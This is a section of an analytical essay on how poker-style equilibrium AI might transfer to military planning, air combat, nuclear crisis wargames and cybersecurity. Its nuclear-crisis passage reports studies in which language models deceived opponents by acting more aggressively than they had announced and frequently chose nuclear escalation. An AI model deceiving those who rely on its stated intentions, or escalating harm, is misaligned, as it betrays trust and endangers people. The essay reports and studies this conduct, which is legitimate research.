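Rowe and Skalnes (2019), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote in *Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* that Libratus could "revolutionize the way that the military plans its missions". Their main reason is that military planners usually have to assume what the enemy will do, while an equilibrium program does not, because it computes a strategy for both sides.

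They sketch a naval game to show how this could work. Two ships move between points on a map, each trying to disable the other without knowing exactly where it is. A ship can scan an area, hide from scans, lay mines or attack, and each side can place two decoys. The rules specify each weapon's range, probability of hitting and damage. A game like this meets the conditions that made poker tractable, and a program could very likely learn to play it very well.

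Rowe and Skalnes did not test this, and they acknowledge the program's limits. It might find that the best plan is to surround its ship with mines and sail in circles, which wins the game but may be useless at sea. It would not account for an enemy retaliating out of anger unless someone had written that into the rules. It also could not plan for a weapon that nobody had described to it. This last limit is a problem for a project on technological surprise, and most of the work in their report uses a different method, an evolutionary search for unfamiliar kinds of vehicle. They also call poker solved, which overstates Libratus's achievement, because nobody knows how exploitable it was.

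Another of their examples is a building that may contain terrorists or civilians. The program would weigh the gain from killing terrorists against the loss from killing civilians. If a commander counts a correct strike as a gain of 10 and a mistaken one as a loss of 30, striking is worthwhile only if the probability that the building contains terrorists exceeds 75%. If a mistake counts as a loss of 90, the threshold rises to 90%. Self-play can't determine which figure is right. Someone has to decide how much a civilian's life counts for, and the program will take that value as given, as it does the size of a pot in poker.

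### The Pentagon's specification

In May 2026 the Pentagon asked small companies for a military system much like Libratus. According to the text published by G2Xchange, the engine must compute approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information. It must learn by self-play in detailed simulations, without assumptions about the enemy's tactics. Above all, it must beat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in exercises.

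The Pentagon says it wants a planning engine because human planners are slow and examine only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. Ordinary machine learning would not help much, because it needs examples and there are none from future wars. The engine must scale from a single flight of aircraft to thousands of units on land, at sea and in the air. It should run on a workstation or a small cluster and offer a usable plan whenever someone stops it. It should also build that plan from parts that commanders recognize, which rules out a single large neural network.

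The poker methods suit many of these requirements. CFR needs no examples to learn from, its average strategy tends to improve the longer it runs, and Libratus ran on ordinary processors, although it used hundreds of machines. The requirement that commanders can understand the plans is harder to meet. Libratus's strategy was a huge collection of probabilities, and the professionals who lost to it could not ask why it had made a bet.

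Applicants needed to already have a mature prototype with measured results against expert human teams, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026). This suggests that officials believed at least one company could meet the requirement, and that no such engine was in general use almost eight years after the Army's contract with Strategy Robot. The call is good evidence that the military takes the transfer view seriously, but it doesn't help show that the view is right.

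Another call, from US Special Operations Command in July, sought game-theoretic plans for a swarm of at least 200 drones. According to the summary in Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026), the contractor must encode "Commander's Intent" in a formal utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a value. This leaves the contractor with the same problem as valuing the ferry or the building.

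### A faster simulator is not a truer one

An engine of this kind can only be as good as the simulation it trains in. The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* is meant to change traditional war games, which slides on the project describe as taking 12 to 18 months, relying on qualitative judgment and having no connection to computer simulation. *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026) reports that Code Metal, a software company, will connect the Pentagon's existing simulation code to AI tools, which should cut analyses from months to days.

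Speed matters a great deal for self-play, but it doesn't make a simulation accurate. If a missile hits 80% of the time in a simulation, but enemy jamming cuts this to 50% in a real war, a program trained in the simulation will rely on the missile too much. A military can check a simulation against past wars and exercises, but not against the next enemy's new equipment.

Nobody seems to have shown publicly that AI improves military planning. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military and would gain from such a finding, says that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools help. It proposes comparing staffs that use AI agents with staffs that don't. NATO held an experiment in November 2025 to find out whether people and AI can work together in a war game, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*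 (2026) lists a Marine Corps tournament of humans against AI among its October stories.

Winning may also be the wrong test. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professionals design war games mainly to study how people reach decisions, which can matter more than the outcome. Human players hold grudges, forget things and want to survive, as real leaders do. A player without these traits makes the game less realistic, however well it plays. Cohen is writing about language models, but the objection applies at least as strongly to an equilibrium engine. It is weaker against the Pentagon's request, which is for winning plans rather than an imitation of a human commander.

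### Dogfights

AI's clearest victories over military experts have been in air combat. In June 2016, seven months before the Libratus match, a program developed by a University of Cincinnati graduate beat Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and combat instructor, in a detailed simulator (Reilly 2016, *Beyond video games*).

In 2020 a program from Heron Systems won every round against an experienced fighter pilot in AlphaDogfight, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, explains that the program relied on gunshots taken while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Air forces ban these shots in training because the aircraft could collide. Nobody had programmed the tactic, and one pilot called such precise shots "almost impossible" for a person.

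However, the task had little in common with poker. The program knew exactly where the other aircraft was, so there was hardly any hidden information. Much of its advantage came from speed, precision and having no fear of death. Although these would count as unfair advantages in a game, Scharre points out that they would be welcome in war.

Physics also makes a dogfight much easier to simulate than a campaign, and there is some evidence that dogfighting skill transfers from simulators to real aircraft. In 2023 AI programs flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, though DARPA did not say who won. DARPA said that the project had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the programs did not transfer unchanged from the simulator.

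Scharre expects AI's speed and coordination to be valuable in war but doubts that the game-playing algorithms would carry over. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but whenever the makers of Dota 2 added a character or changed the map, OpenAI Five's developers had to modify the network to fit, a process they called "surgery". A wartime enemy will also change conditions, but without announcing the changes.

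### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models can take part in a crisis simulation without anyone first writing a complete set of rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models did the following:

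1. They assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

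| Model | Games won against other models | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 7% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident after making an extreme choice. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

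The models also deceived each other. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than announced. This fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception better than a balanced poker bluff does, because it worked by first giving the opponent a reason to believe Claude. But all three models, like Cicero, had learned from human writing and may have copied the tactic from it.

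GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of the open-ended games it took part in. With a deadline, it won six of eight games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

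In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that the goal mattered too. Their models played two nuclear states with a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the models could write any move instead of choosing from a list, so it isn't clear which difference from Payne's design was responsible.

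Two other things limit what a government can learn from Payne's results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas in a real nuclear crisis both sides can lose everything, so a high score in this simulation does not measure good judgment in a crisis. The natural way to assess that judgment is to compare the models with people. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario, and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

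Success at other games did not predict how the models ranked. GPT-5.2 had come first in Vals AI's poker ranking, and Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two leaders at chess and Werewolf in Game Arena, but Claude Sonnet 4 won the most crises. Twelve games per model are too few to support a firm conclusion, because a model no better than its opponents would win at least 8 of them about 19% of the time.

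### Finding flaws in software and cryptography

By late 2026 AI was having serious effects on cybersecurity. In October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

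Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

A contest with known answers gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds at the more routine task of finding software flaws. For the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source software and had seven teams' systems look for them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the combined total is higher than any single system's. But the organizers had no product to sell and scored every team by the same rules.

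The finalists combined language models with conventional tools for testing software. None of these results came from or required a program that computes equilibria. A software flaw doesn't change in response to someone looking for it, so finding one is much more like proving a theorem than playing against an opponent. That is why models trained on code and mathematics are good at it. Hidden information, which the builders thought poker and cybersecurity had in common, has little to do with finding flaws.

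### Defending a network

Monitoring a network is much more like poker, because the intruder tries to avoid notice and can't tell real machines from decoys. Equilibrium methods are more likely to suit this task than any other in cybersecurity.

Researchers have applied game theory to simplified versions of network defence for years, for instance to decide where to put decoys. But there has been no public test, comparable to the Libratus poker match, of an equilibrium program defending a realistic network against leading human intruders. The best-known public contests, the CAGE challenges, come from defence researchers in the United States, Britain and allied countries. In these contests, a program defends a small simulated network and loses points when an intruder gains control of machines or when its own countermeasures disrupt users.

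The winner of the second challenge, in 2022, learned with PPO, one of the general methods that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. It identified which of two scripted intruders it was facing from the intruder's first moves, then switched to a strategy trained against that one. This works very well in the contest, but it is not an equilibrium strategy, which would also have to hold up against intruders nobody had scripted. The KataGo results suggest that a defence like this could do very badly against an attacker who trained to beat it.

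The scoring is also debatable. Disconnecting a suspicious machine might stop a theft or might halt a hospital's admissions for an hour, and a hospital should weigh theft against disruption differently than a shop does. The contest has to assign one fixed score to each, so a defender tuned to those scores may make the wrong trade-offs on almost every real network.

### Which tasks can a program practise for?

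The table compares the tasks by whether a computer can simulate them accurately and whether anyone knows what the outcomes are worth.

| Task | Accurate simulator? | Known payoffs? | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Yes, a copy of the software | Mostly, since a computer can test a suspected flaw | Serious flaws in widely used software |
| Dogfighting | Fairly good, because the physics is known | Mostly | Wins over experts in simulators; test flights |
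| Scheduling patrols | Yes, for simple schedules | Estimated | In use since 2007; little measured evidence |
| Defending a network | Only for small networks | Disputed | Wins over scripted intruders |
| Planning a campaign | Partial, and hard to check | Set by commanders | Contracts and calls for proposals |
| Handling a nuclear crisis | No | No | Simulations that nobody can check against reality |

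The strongest results are at the top. Patrol scheduling is the main case in which people use equilibrium calculations despite uncertain payoffs, probably because guards would otherwise follow habits that an attacker can learn. The order fits the methods view, which predicts that AI would advance fastest where a computer can check the result. It fits the transfer view less well, because AI has done best on software flaws and dogfights, which involve less strategic hiding than the tasks below them.

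The game milestones gave some early warning, since anyone who took the builders' list of applications seriously had years to prepare. But people were already worried about AI in both fields, and the poker results didn't help predict which tasks would come first or when. They gave reason to expect programs that outwit an opponent, but programs that read code and do mathematics found the flaws in PHP and in cryptography. Poker was still a poor gauge of that danger in June 2026, when no language model had yet beaten GTO Wizard's poker program. Less than six months later, two companies were warning governments about what their models had found.
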